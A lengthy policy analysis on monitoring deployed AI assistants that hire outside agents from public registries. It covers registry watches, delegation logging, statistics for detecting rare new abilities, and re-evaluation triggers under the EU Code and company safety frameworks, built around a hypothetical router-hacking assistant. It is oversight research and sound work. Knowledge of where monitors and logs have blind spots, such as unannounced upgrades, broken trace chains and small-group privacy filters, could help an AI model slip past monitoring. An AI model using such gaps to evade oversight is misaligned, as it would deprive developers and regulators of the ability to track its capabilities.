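AISI's census could not have detected silent upgrades either, because Stein read each server's description only once. A developer can detect them by repeating the probe on agents it already knows. Doing this every month for 50 agents would cost at most $2,000 in fees and would also catch agents that get worse.

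Stein adds that counting public tools has a more basic limit. It will stop being useful if AI systems start to build their own tools as they need them. For example, a converter that an assistant wrote for itself would not appear in any directory.

### Who could run a shared watch

One organisation could collect entries, merge duplicates and check which ones respond for all developers, since these tasks are the same for each of them. If ten developers each ran this procedure, they would collect the same listings ten times and probe many of the same false alarms.

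AISI is an obvious candidate to run such a watch. It already publishes a dashboard of monthly tool installations, and it carried out its census with the Bank of England. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein used the data to track tools that can make payments. A watch for capability evaluations would also have to include agent cards, regular checks of the same entries, and tests of what the listed agents and tools can do.

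The bodies that maintain the protocols could make tracking easier. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also maintains MCP. The Linux Foundation had earlier put consolidating registry work on A2A's roadmap. One common registry would be far easier to monitor than 41 directories. But an organisation that exists to promote a protocol may not want to publish bad news about agents that use it.

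In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the China Internet Network Information Center, propose a more centralised system modelled on the one that matches web addresses to computers. A central authority would approve registries, and search services would copy the listings of every approved registry and answer queries about what agents can do. Someone tracking new agents could then find them through a single search service. Public logs would also show changes to an agent's registered identity, but not unannounced upgrades. The search services would not list agents outside the approved registries, and countries might not agree on who should run the central authority.

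A shared watch should not publish all its findings, because a list of which agents can handle the stages where each system is weak would be useful to an attacker. The collected listings could be public while each developer keeps its weak stages and probe results private, but every developer would then have to do its own probing. Alternatively, developers could send AISI their probe tasks in confidence, and AISI could run them on new agents and tell each developer which agents passed.

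## Monitoring how the deployed system uses outside agents

Public listings show a developer which agents its system could hire, but not which ones the system actually hires or what it achieves with them. To find that out, the developer needs post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence after release about what a system does and can do. When a system delegates work, several organisations each hold part of that evidence.

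### Who can see a delegated task

Suppose the company behind the router assistant built the harness but rents the model, which runs on the model developer's servers. The company sees the most, because its harness handles the user's request, the registry search, the payment and the files sent and received. The model developer sees each request to the model, including any text the harness copied in from a remote agent. The remote agent's operator sees the task the agent received, the agent's work and any further agents it hired, but not the user's wider purpose. The registry's operator sees searches, and payments if the registry handles them. The user sees the request, the answer and whatever progress the product displays.

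The table follows one router job through their logs.

| Step | Who records it | Where the record breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for flaws in a router | Deploying company | No break |
| The model decides to look for help | Deploying company, model developer | The model developer sees separate requests with no job number |
| The assistant searches the registry | Deploying company, registry | The registry may not learn whether the search led to a hire |
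| The assistant sends the software for conversion | Deploying company, agent's operator | The two logs may share only a task identifier |
| The conversion agent hires a chip specialist | The two agents' operators | The deploying company sees nothing |
| Source code comes back and the model finds a flaw | Deploying company, model developer | The model developer may not know who produced the source code |
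| The user tries the flaw on a real router | User | Nobody else learns whether the answer was right |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into sessions. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because that is its own product.

Operators could repair some of the breaks in the records between firms. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* advises clients and remote agents to pass trace identifiers to each other, so that every firm's log entries for a job share an identifier. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional add-on that records an agent's steps, including the tools and agents it called. A second agent's steps appear in the record only if that agent also supports the add-on, and an operator that wants to protect its methods has little reason to support it.

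*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a log entry for every A2A task. Its twelve fields include both agents' identities, the skill used, the permissions granted, the outcome, and identifiers linking the task to the one that caused it. To track capability, the router company would also need to record the version listed on the agent's card, the price, and whether the result was good.

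Piecing a job together afterwards is unreliable even within one company. Suppose two employees of the same customer ask about the same router on the same afternoon, and the assistant pays for a conversion for each of them. If the log entries carry no job number, the log would be the same if the two conversions were swapped between the jobs. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove the general result in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. If nothing in the log depends on which delegation authorised each event, at least two different assignments of events to delegations fit the same log, and nobody can tell from the log alone which is true. The short example in their paper doesn't illustrate this, because the two assignments it compares are identical, but the proof works without it.

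A session number is only a partial fix, because one job can run over several sessions and each hired agent starts its own. Mishra and Sharad recommend labeling every action, as it happens, with a lasting identifier and the identifier of the delegation it came from. A search for one job then also returns the work of agents further down the chain, as long as their operators record the same identifiers. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists as unsolved the related problem of how several firms, each with part of the record, could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the whole.

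*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person everywhere they ran agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 and on its review of 87 papers. It reports that logs are fragmented, that developers, hosts and deployers each have partial information, and that nobody has settled who should do the monitoring. These are experts' views, taken from NIST staff's notes, and the report does not measure how common the problems are. It covers only an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, which leaves out agents further down a chain.

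Even with complete logs, a single company would miss patterns that run across many companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this a population-scale monitoring gap. If a new agent gives forty companies' assistants one surprising success each, every company sees a single odd result. The study recommends shared incident reports and pooled data for groups of organisations that have agreed common rules, but users of an open registry usually have no such agreement.

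### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights may see none of this activity, because anyone can run the model on their own computers with their own harness without sending requests to the developer. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Companies that host or deploy the model may have no duty to share their logs, and an attacker who runs it privately will not report anything.

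The developer can search public code and forums for harnesses built around its model, ask hosting companies for totals, and study any product it runs itself. But it has no count of delegated work, so it could not apply a condition like the router company's 5% limit on security work sent to unfamiliar agents. It has to rely on tracking the supply of agents and on its own tests. Because it cannot recall the model after a bad result, it has good reason to leave a wider safety margin before release.

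### Four measures of use

A deploying company with good logs can calculate four useful measures:

- **Share of tasks delegated:** the number of jobs in which the assistant hired at least one remote agent, divided by all jobs of that kind. The log has to distinguish a job without delegation from a job with missing records, or a logging fault will look like a fall in delegation.
- **New remote agents per week:** the number of agents that received their first job from the assistant that week. The company should also record how much work they received, since one trial job matters less than a regular arrangement.
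- **Success with and without delegation:** the success rates of the two groups of jobs, separately for each kind of job.
- **Kinds of task first completed after a new agent appeared:** tasks that the assistant had attempted and failed until it could hire that agent.

Comparing jobs with and without delegation can be misleading because the assistant will tend to delegate the jobs it finds hard. Suppose it never delegates easy jobs and completes 80% of them. It always delegates hard jobs and completes 40% of them, but would complete only 15% alone. The logged success rate would be 80% without delegation and 40% with it, even though delegation raised success on hard jobs by 25 percentage points.

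The company can make a fairer comparison by switching off hiring for a small random sample of jobs. With 200 hard jobs in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points. The company can then rerun the jobs in the sample with hiring allowed, so those customers wait longer but don't get a worse answer.

A first success is evidence of a new ability only if the assistant had failed often enough before. If its true success rate on some task was already 1%, it would have a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. Few kinds of task will have 300 recorded failures, so the company will usually need to confirm an apparent new ability by rerunning old jobs. Someone also has to check that the answer was right, because a satisfied customer may never have tested it.

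### Easier tasks and different users

The overall success rate can rise without any change in the assistant or the agents it hires. Suppose 40% of March's jobs are easy, with an 80% success rate, and the rest are hard, with a 15% success rate. The overall rate is 41%. If an advertising campaign brings in hobbyists and easy jobs reach 70% of the total in May, the overall rate rises to 60.5% with neither rate changed. To check for this, the company can apply May's success rates to March's mix of jobs. Here that gives 41% again, so the whole increase came from the change in the mix.

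This only corrects for differences that the company has recorded. The company can also compare customers who were active in both months, but they will have gained experience and may use the system differently. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it work without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Rerunning saved March jobs in May, with and without the conversion agent, is a stronger check. The company can also check jobs that the agent can't help with, such as reviewing source code that the customer supplies. If success rose just as much on those jobs, the agent probably isn't the cause.

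### An agent that changed between releases

Zara is a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 of its interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Human reviewers had scored the recordings against a checklist covering nine areas, such as response delays and the structure of the conversation.

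The raw scores were almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a stricter reviewer had joined in May, who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. The change in the average score between two batches is, apart from sampling noise,

change in the agent + Σ (change in a reviewer's share of the batch × that reviewer's severity).

Between 9 May and 10 August, the new reviewer's share rose from zero to 43%, which lowered the average by 0.34 (0.43 × 0.79). Zara's adjusted score rose by 0.48 over the same period, so the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the adjusted score rose by 0.53. The researchers could separate the two effects because the original reviewer had scored part of every batch.

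The same error can occur when a language model does the scoring, because a new version of that model is in effect a new reviewer. Before changing versions, a company should have the old and new versions score the same jobs.

Zara's performance also changed when micro1 had not released anything. The firm logged three releases that affected the agent's behaviour, but the largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release. The data are not enough to identify the cause. Somebody may have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated the model without changing its name. The applicant pool may also have changed, since software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May.

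Zhang and Esposito used the unexplained movement to estimate how long an evaluation stays informative. The uncertainty reaches *D*, the size of change that matters, after (*D*² − *P*)/*q* weeks, where *P* is the variance of the error in the last measurement and *q* is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. They set *D* at 0.20, the largest change around a release. With *q* at 0.086² and *P* at about 0.003, this gives five weeks. The data are consistent with anything from 1 to 21 weeks, and the researchers found no clear unexplained movement in the overall score apart from the jump in May. Five weeks is therefore a rough figure for one agent, and other companies would need to calculate their own.

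Support tickets provided some independent evidence that Zara had improved. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. The researchers did not study remote agents, so their results can't show how often a new one causes such a change.

The reviewers' overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 on a pre-release version of Zara, while the checklist scores barely changed. A monitor that checks only for listed abilities could similarly miss an unexpected one.

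### Anthropic's study of autonomy

Anthropic combined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' systems with data from whole Claude Code sessions. The median Claude Code turn (the work between one user message and the next stop) lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that new users and a shift from holiday projects to office work may explain the fall.

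Turn length is a poor measure of delegation because agents that work in parallel can finish sooner. The study counts messages to other agents as one kind of tool use but gives no separate figure for them. It covers one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls. Claude did the classifying and could not reliably tell real work from security tests. The study shows how much a model developer can learn from its own traffic, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems use outside agents.

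### Catching a rare ability

A new ability may at first appear in very few sessions. If it appears in a share *p* of sessions and the company examines *n* sessions chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one that shows the ability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an ability that appears in 1 session in 10,000, a sample of 20,000 gives an 86% chance and 30,000 gives 95%.

These figures hold only if the monitor recognises the ability every time. If it recognises only half the cases, 20,000 sessions give a 63% chance of detecting the ability at least once, and a 95% chance requires about 60,000. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 session in 1,000 would also produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 sessions, alongside about three real cases.

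Delegation logs can greatly reduce the number of sessions the company has to review to find a new ability. Suppose 2% of sessions use a newly hired agent, and the ability appears only in those sessions, in 1 of every 200. A random sample of 600 of them then gives a 95% chance of catching it. This would miss an ability that came from an unannounced upgrade to a familiar agent, so the company should also sample some of the other sessions. Sampling won't detect an ability that appears only in the sessions of a customer whose contract forbids the company to look at them.

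### Privacy

Examining thousands of sessions involves looking at customers' requests and the files they sent. For the router company, those files could include unpublished software with unfixed flaws. Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to business customers can stop firms from sharing logs, and that timestamps and activity details can help identify a user.

These objections are strong against keeping every conversation but much weaker against keeping delegation records. To count delegated tasks and new agents, the company needs only the job number, the kind of job, the agent's address and the time. Mishra and Sharad designed their records so that investigators can reconstruct a delegation without reading prompts or files. Judging whether a job succeeded, or whether an ability is new, does require reading some of the content.

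Privacy-preserving analysis partly solves this problem. A language model reads and labels the sessions, and staff see only totals for groups above a minimum size. The method works at scale. In a later study, Anthropic used it on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But it suits common behaviour better than rare behaviour. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic excluded any group with too few tool calls or customers. A similar rule would probably remove the three real cases in the router company's 30,000 sessions.

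The company could keep the minimum size for general statistics and make a narrow exception for security jobs that use a new agent. An automatic filter would flag these jobs, a named reviewer would read them, and the company would delete the copies after a fixed period. The company would need to tell customers about this in advance. A few customers would lose some privacy, which is hard to avoid when looking for rare events.

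### What the EU Code requires

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code commits signatories to post-market monitoring, which means gathering information that helps them judge whether a risk is still acceptable and whether they need to update their report to the European AI Office. They also promise to make their best efforts to gather information for forecasting when one of their models will pass the highest risk level their models have reached so far.

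Samwald and colleagues list eleven example monitoring methods, which developers must take into account but need not adopt. The methods include user feedback, incident reports, rewards for finding flaws, searches of code repositories and forums, and privacy-preserving logging. Monitoring can cover a model's affordances as well as its capabilities, and remote agents that the model can reach would reasonably count as affordances. None of the examples mentions records of delegated tasks.

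A developer that runs its own products on its model has to monitor the model as part of those products. When another company builds the assistant, Measure 3.5 gives the model developer no right to that company's logs. The Code's introduction encourages agreements to share such information, so the developer would have to negotiate access.

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions on the market, to those versions' reasoning where available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply to models that qualify as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. For a system that hires agents, this access may be more useful than extra logging, because evaluators can connect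 the model to a registry and try tasks that no customer has attempted.

### What people tried and what the system could do

Usage data covers only what people asked for. If no customer uploads router software after April, the new ability won't appear in the logs, even though the conversion agent is available. People also tend to ask for less than a system can do. Anthropic compared its longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The figures are not directly comparable, since one is the model's running time and the other is how long a person would need. But Anthropic concluded from its data as a whole that models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

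Someone planning an attack would try harder than that, probably on a system whose logs nobody reads. A verified success in the logs proves that the system can do a task, but the lack of one is little evidence that it can't unless people have made many serious attempts. Most of the router company's customers won't have attempted dangerous tasks, so the company has to attempt them itself, using the agents it has found in its logs and by monitoring the registries.

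## Deciding when to test again

The router company can now learn about outside agents by watching public listings and checking its own delegation logs, but it still has to decide when to repeat the January evaluation. It can't do so after every new listing, because about 11,000 tools appear in an average month. If it waits until it next changes the assistant, the conversion agent could go untested for a long time. The company needs re-evaluation triggers, which are dates, events or measured changes that oblige someone to test again.

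### Dates, events and measured changes

A date is the easiest trigger to enforce. If the company has promised a full test every six months, anyone can check whether it ran one, and the test goes ahead even if nobody has noticed a change. But new agents can become available at any time, and if one appears the day after a test, the next test is almost six months away.

An event trigger can start a test within days. The company might retest when it raises the assistant's spending limit, when a new agent passes its probe, or when somebody uses a similar assistant in an attack. Event triggers work only for events the company anticipated and can observe. If a provider upgrades a familiar agent without announcing it, the upgrade won't trigger a test.

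The company repeats a small test at regular intervals and acts if the score rises by more than a set limit. This can reveal a gain whatever caused it, but scores also move by chance. Suppose the company makes 100 attempts a month using the live registry and compares the result with January's 14.8%. If the attempts are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points. Chance alone would then cause a false alarm about one month in ten with a limit of 5 points, and about one month in 200 with a limit of 10 points. With the conversion agent, which raises the actual result to about 40%, the score would pass either limit almost every time. With a real gain of 5 points, the score would pass the 10-point limit only about one month in eight.

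Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a measured score to trigger further tests before release. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and runs harder, more realistic tests. If the challenges are equally difficult and the attempts independent, a model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt would be expected to solve about 75% of the challenges (1 − 0.87¹⁰). This makes the trigger quite sensitive, which is reasonable for a test that takes little effort and is used only to decide whether to run one that takes much more.

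### How long a gain goes unnoticed

If tests take place every *T* months and a gain arrives at a random time, the average wait until the next test is *T*/2. With six-monthly tests that is three months. If each test catches a gain with probability *q*, independently of earlier tests, the average delay is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2).

Even if a monthly screen catches only 60% of gains each time, it detects a gain after about 1.2 months on average (1/0.6 − 0.5), much sooner than the six-monthly test.

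The benefit of repeating a screen depends heavily on whether its misses are independent from one run to the next. A screen based on listings will probably miss a capable agent described as a "file helper" this month and again next month. If the screen can never detect 40% of gains, the company will discover those only through a full test, however often it repeats the screen.

The table compares schedules using the invented staff hours from earlier sections. The January evaluation took two engineers three weeks, or about 240 hours, and the monthly check of listings takes 57 hours. The figures assume that a full test never misses a gain.

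| Schedule | Average delay | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every six months | 3.0 months | 480 |
| Full test every three months | 1.5 months | 960 |
| Full test every month | 0.5 months | 2,880 |
| Monthly screen and six-monthly full test, with independent misses | 1.0 month | 1,160 |
| Monthly screen and six-monthly full test, with 40% of gains invisible to the screen | 1.5 months | 1,160 |

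In the last row, the average delay with the screen is no shorter than with a full test every three months, and the screen costs more. But it finds the gains it can detect in half a month on average, which is valuable if those are the most dangerous ones. A company can tell which row is closer to its own situation by checking whether its screen repeatedly missed the same gains before a full test found them.

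Running full tests more often can also make each one worse. According to a version history published by Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic reported that the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a company's account of why it relaxed its own rule, but the concern is reasonable. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a team that tested every month would barely finish one round before starting the next.

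The delays in the table run only until the test that finds the gain begins, so that working time adds to them. If a full test takes a month, a company that tests every six months learns of a gain about four months after it happens, on average.

False alarms can cancel out the time saved by screening. If one false alarm a month led to a full test, those tests would take 2,880 hours a year, as much as running a full test every month without screening. An alarm should therefore lead first to a targeted test of the affected stage, and to a full test only if the targeted result is worrying.

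### A model of ageing evidence

A company could also set the interval according to how quickly its evidence becomes unreliable. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a framework for decisions about AI systems in which a decision needs renewed support as the evidence behind it ages. They write Conf(*D* | *E*) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that evidence *E* justifies decision *D*, such as keeping a system in use. The decision is justified while this confidence exceeds a threshold τ, which should be higher where mistakes would do more harm. Without new evidence, confidence falls roughly as

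Conf(*t*) = Conf₀ × e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀)),

where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, *t*₀, and λ is the rate of decay. The decision loses its support after ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ. Srivastava and Sah conclude that the interval between tests should depend on a measured decay rate rather than on calendar convention.

Suppose the router company was 95% confident in its January conclusion and wants to stay above 80%. If each month brings a 6% chance of an agent that overturns the conclusion, λ is about 0.062, and the company should retest after 2.8 months.

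Srivastava and Sah present the curve as an illustration. In a footnote, they say real decay is often uneven and frequently comes in jumps, for instance when a competing system appears. They suggest a more faithful model would let λ vary at random and respond to signals from the environment. The curve also falls to zero in the long run, whereas elsewhere in the paper confidence falls to the level it would have with no evidence.

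The exponential curve can still be right on average when change comes in jumps. If jumps arrive at a constant rate, the chance that none has happened yet falls exponentially, which is how a 6% monthly risk gave the 2.8 months. But the January conclusion holds until the conversion agent appears and then fails at once, rather than becoming slightly less true each month. So the curve is useful for choosing the next test date when the company knows nothing else, though it can't replace watching for the jump.

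The rate is also very hard to estimate. If the company watches for a year and sees no jump, it can rule out only a monthly risk above 22% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). At that risk, it should retest after three weeks. Srivastava and Sah suggest that some AI agents may need a new assessment within weeks while a simple, stable system could go for years, but they don't measure the rate for any system.

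### Trigger points in the EU Code

The EU Code combines frequent small tests with occasional full assessments. Measure 1.2 commits developers to "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. These don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for full evaluations. Developers run them at trigger points they choose, based on factors such as time, computing used, development stage, user access or affordances. If the results are worrying, the developer may need to test more widely or carry out a full assessment.

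A developer could therefore choose a trigger based on which outside agents its model can reach. Measure 1.2 does not require this, because its list consists of examples. But the developer must describe and justify its trigger points in the safety framework it gives the European AI Office. A developer whose model will hire agents would have some difficulty justifying trigger points based only on training compute, which stays fixed after release.

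The Code requires a full assessment before release and again when certain conditions in Measure 7.6 apply. Under that measure, a developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds. The table applies them to the conversion agent, assuming the company behind the router assistant also developed the model and signed the Code.

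| Ground for an update | Does the April listing meet it? |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer stated in its first report has come true | Yes, if the developer included a condition about outside agents |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for example through access to additional tools | Probably, but it depends on the meaning of "access" |
| The model's use or its integration into AI systems has changed materially | Not at first, because the harness and registry connection are the same; possibly later, if customers start using the assistant for different work |
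| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | No, because a listing alone is neither |
| Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the evaluations, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate | Yes |

The last ground fits the case best. The Code's glossary describes external validity as the quality that lets people use a test result as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. January's result of 14.8% is no longer a reasonable proxy, because a user can now direct the assistant to the conversion agent. This ground applies even though a stranger caused the development.

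It is less clear whether the ground about affordances applies. The glossary doesn't define "affordances", but the Code lists access to other AI systems first under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The assistant gained access to another AI system, the conversion agent, in April. A developer could argue that the assistant's access consists of its registry connection, which hasn't changed since January. The text doesn't settle the question, but treating the new agent as a change in affordances seems better, because the risk depends on what the assistant can get through the connection. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

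A developer has to complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. If it never looks at the registry, it may stay unaware for months. The Code partly guards against this by committing developers to monitor their models after release and to gather information about the wider market when they do a full assessment.

The timing also depends on who makes the change. If the developer built the conversion agent into its model's tools, it would have to finish a full assessment and update its report before release. When a third party publishes the agent, users can benefit from it immediately, and the assessment comes afterwards. The developer could hardly have assessed the agent first unless it had restricted the assistant to an approved list.

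### The six-monthly update and its exemptions

Under Measure 7.6, developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. Each update requires a full assessment, so this could be an effective backstop. Developers can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so they don't have to repeat every test.

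An exemption applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report. The router developer might claim it because neither the weights nor the harness has changed, but the claim fails if affordances include the outside agents that the model can reach. Even a small change in those agents would then rule out the exemption, which, unlike the ground for an early update, doesn't contain the word "materially". On a strict reading, a model connected to a busy public registry could almost never qualify.

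If "affordances" means only the developer's own connections, the six-monthly deadline might not apply in this case. The developer would still have to update its report if it learned that the evaluation had lost its external validity, but it would have to notice this without a scheduled review. The exemption would remove the deadline when it is most useful as a backstop, which is another reason to prefer the broader reading.

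A model is also exempt if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. The limit to a developer's most capable models may matter more in practice, because an older model may drop out of the six-monthly duty once the developer has released several better ones, even if assistants built on it are still running. A cheap older model with access to good agents could become considerably more capable, and only the general duty to respond to known problems would cover it.

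The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act rather than the Code, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. A developer that wants to rely on the narrow meaning of "affordances" would be wise to ask the AI Office first.

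### Company frameworks

The large developers also have their own rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of an individual model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly.

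Both of those events concern Anthropic's own models, so a new agent on a public registry would not trigger an early analysis, even if it greatly helped an existing Claude model. The regular report could still cover the agent, because each report includes evidence about every covered model's capabilities and any other considerations material to the analysis. But the policy does not commit Anthropic to rerunning an old model's tests for each report, so whether it detects the agent's effect depends on whether its staff think to check for it.

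Meta publishes a preparedness report when it releases a new model, or significantly changes an existing one in a way that materially increases dangerous capabilities. Its examples of such changes include new tools and agent harnesses. It also promises to update a report promptly after "a change in circumstances that materially alters our previous risk assessment". Its examples here are a major incident and the release of a model's weights after a period of restricted access. The wording is broad enough to include a new agent built by an outside developer, although neither example resembles one.

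Meta also comes closest to testing for the problem before release. It sets up the model for testing in a way that accounts for tools and harnesses "in the current ecosystem" that could improve it, and may examine how the model could divide a dangerous task with other models. This improves the first evaluation but doesn't account for tools and harnesses that appear after the test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new models and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. These triggers depend on what OpenAI does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI can also revisit existing assessments if new data emerges, which leaves some room to account for outside developments. The article doesn't specify which data would require a reassessment.

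That framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising it after Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI still made that decision under the existing framework. The company describes Astra's ability as what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so a change in the available tools could in principle affect whether a model meets the threshold.

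The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, since revised, set out a plan to test the company's most powerful models regularly. It combined these tests with an alert threshold, a score low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. If Google DeepMind tested less often, it would need a lower threshold to give the same protection. The tests measured the model, although Google DeepMind aimed to run it in the kind of harness that others were likely to build.

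### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and their framework must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. An assistant that gains a capability because someone else published an agent has not been modified in the ordinary sense, so the law would probably not require a new report.

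SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A framework must describe any criteria that trigger updates, so if a developer included a trigger based on outside agents, California could enforce it. Developers may keep such legal commitments separate from their main policies. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents.

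New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's approach, including annual reviews and reports on new or substantially modified models, so it has the same gap.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how the companies organise oversight, not when they should retest a system. The standards would be a natural place for a retesting rule, and an outside auditor could check whether companies follow it.

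| Rules | Main triggers | What the triggers depend on |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Six months; changed affordances or integrations; incidents; evaluations that have lost external validity | The model, the developer's changes and the outside world |
| Anthropic | Three to six months; a significantly more capable or riskier model | The calendar and Anthropic's own models |
| Meta | New models; significant changes; changed circumstances | Mostly Meta's own changes, with wording broad enough for outside events |
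| OpenAI | New or changed deployments; new data | Mostly OpenAI's own changes, though new data could come from outside |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025 version) | Regular tests; alert thresholds | The model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Annual framework review; new or substantially modified models | The calendar and the developer's own changes |
| White House accord | Deadlines for safety teams, auditors and control standards | The company's organisation |

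Of these, only the EU Code lists a trigger for retesting that clearly covers a capability gain caused by someone other than the developer. The others were written mainly for cases where a developer releases or changes a model, which until recently was how nearly all large gains happened.

### Updating only after a major change in risk

Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after a minor change, including a minor new tool, even if the change increases a relevant capability. It writes a new report only for larger changes. There are good arguments for reserving updates for major shifts in risk. Most new agents, like the menu planner, make no difference to dangerous tasks. Retesting an old system often takes time from the people who test new models, which usually pose the larger risk. Readers may also stop paying attention if they receive a steady stream of reports with no findings.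 The EU Code partly supports this approach, since it includes an instruction to developers not to duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

A developer often can't tell whether the risk has changed without running a test. In the router case, the risk changed when a single new entry, the conversion agent, was added to a registry. Nothing in its listing would have distinguished it from an ordinary programming tool.

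Minor changes can also combine into a major one, as in the earlier example where two new agents together added far more than either did alone. A developer that judged each addition separately might call both minor. It also has a commercial interest in calling them minor, because a new report takes time and could lead to restrictions on a product.

The argument is strong for full assessments and formal reports, which are expensive, but much weaker for a probe that costs $40 in agents' fees. A developer can run cheap tests often and save the full assessment for when one of them finds something. Meta already follows this pattern before release, using simple hacking challenges to decide whether a model needs harder ones.

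### A trigger rule for the router assistant

The router company could combine a date, events and measured changes in a rule like this:

1. **Date.** The company starts a full test no more than six months after the last one, even if nothing seems to have changed.
2. **Outside events.** It starts a targeted test within five working days if an agent passes the probe for one of the assistant's weak stages, or if somebody causes or nearly causes serious harm with this assistant or a similar one.
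3. **Its own changes.** It runs a targeted test before it raises the spending limit, widens the assistant's permissions or connects another registry.
4. **Measured changes.** Each month it makes 100 attempts using the live registry. It starts a targeted test if the score is at least 10 points above the last full result, or if more than 5% of that month's delegated security work went to agents missing from the last environment snapshot.
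5. **Escalation.** It moves to a full test at once if the targeted test puts the best achievable success rate above 27%, the highest acceptable score when the next review is six months away.
6. **Responsibility.** A named person outside the product team makes these decisions. That person can decline to test after an alarm only by recording a reason, which the evaluators check at the next full test.

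The monthly limit is 24.8%, just below the 27% ceiling. The company should lower both if it runs full tests less often.

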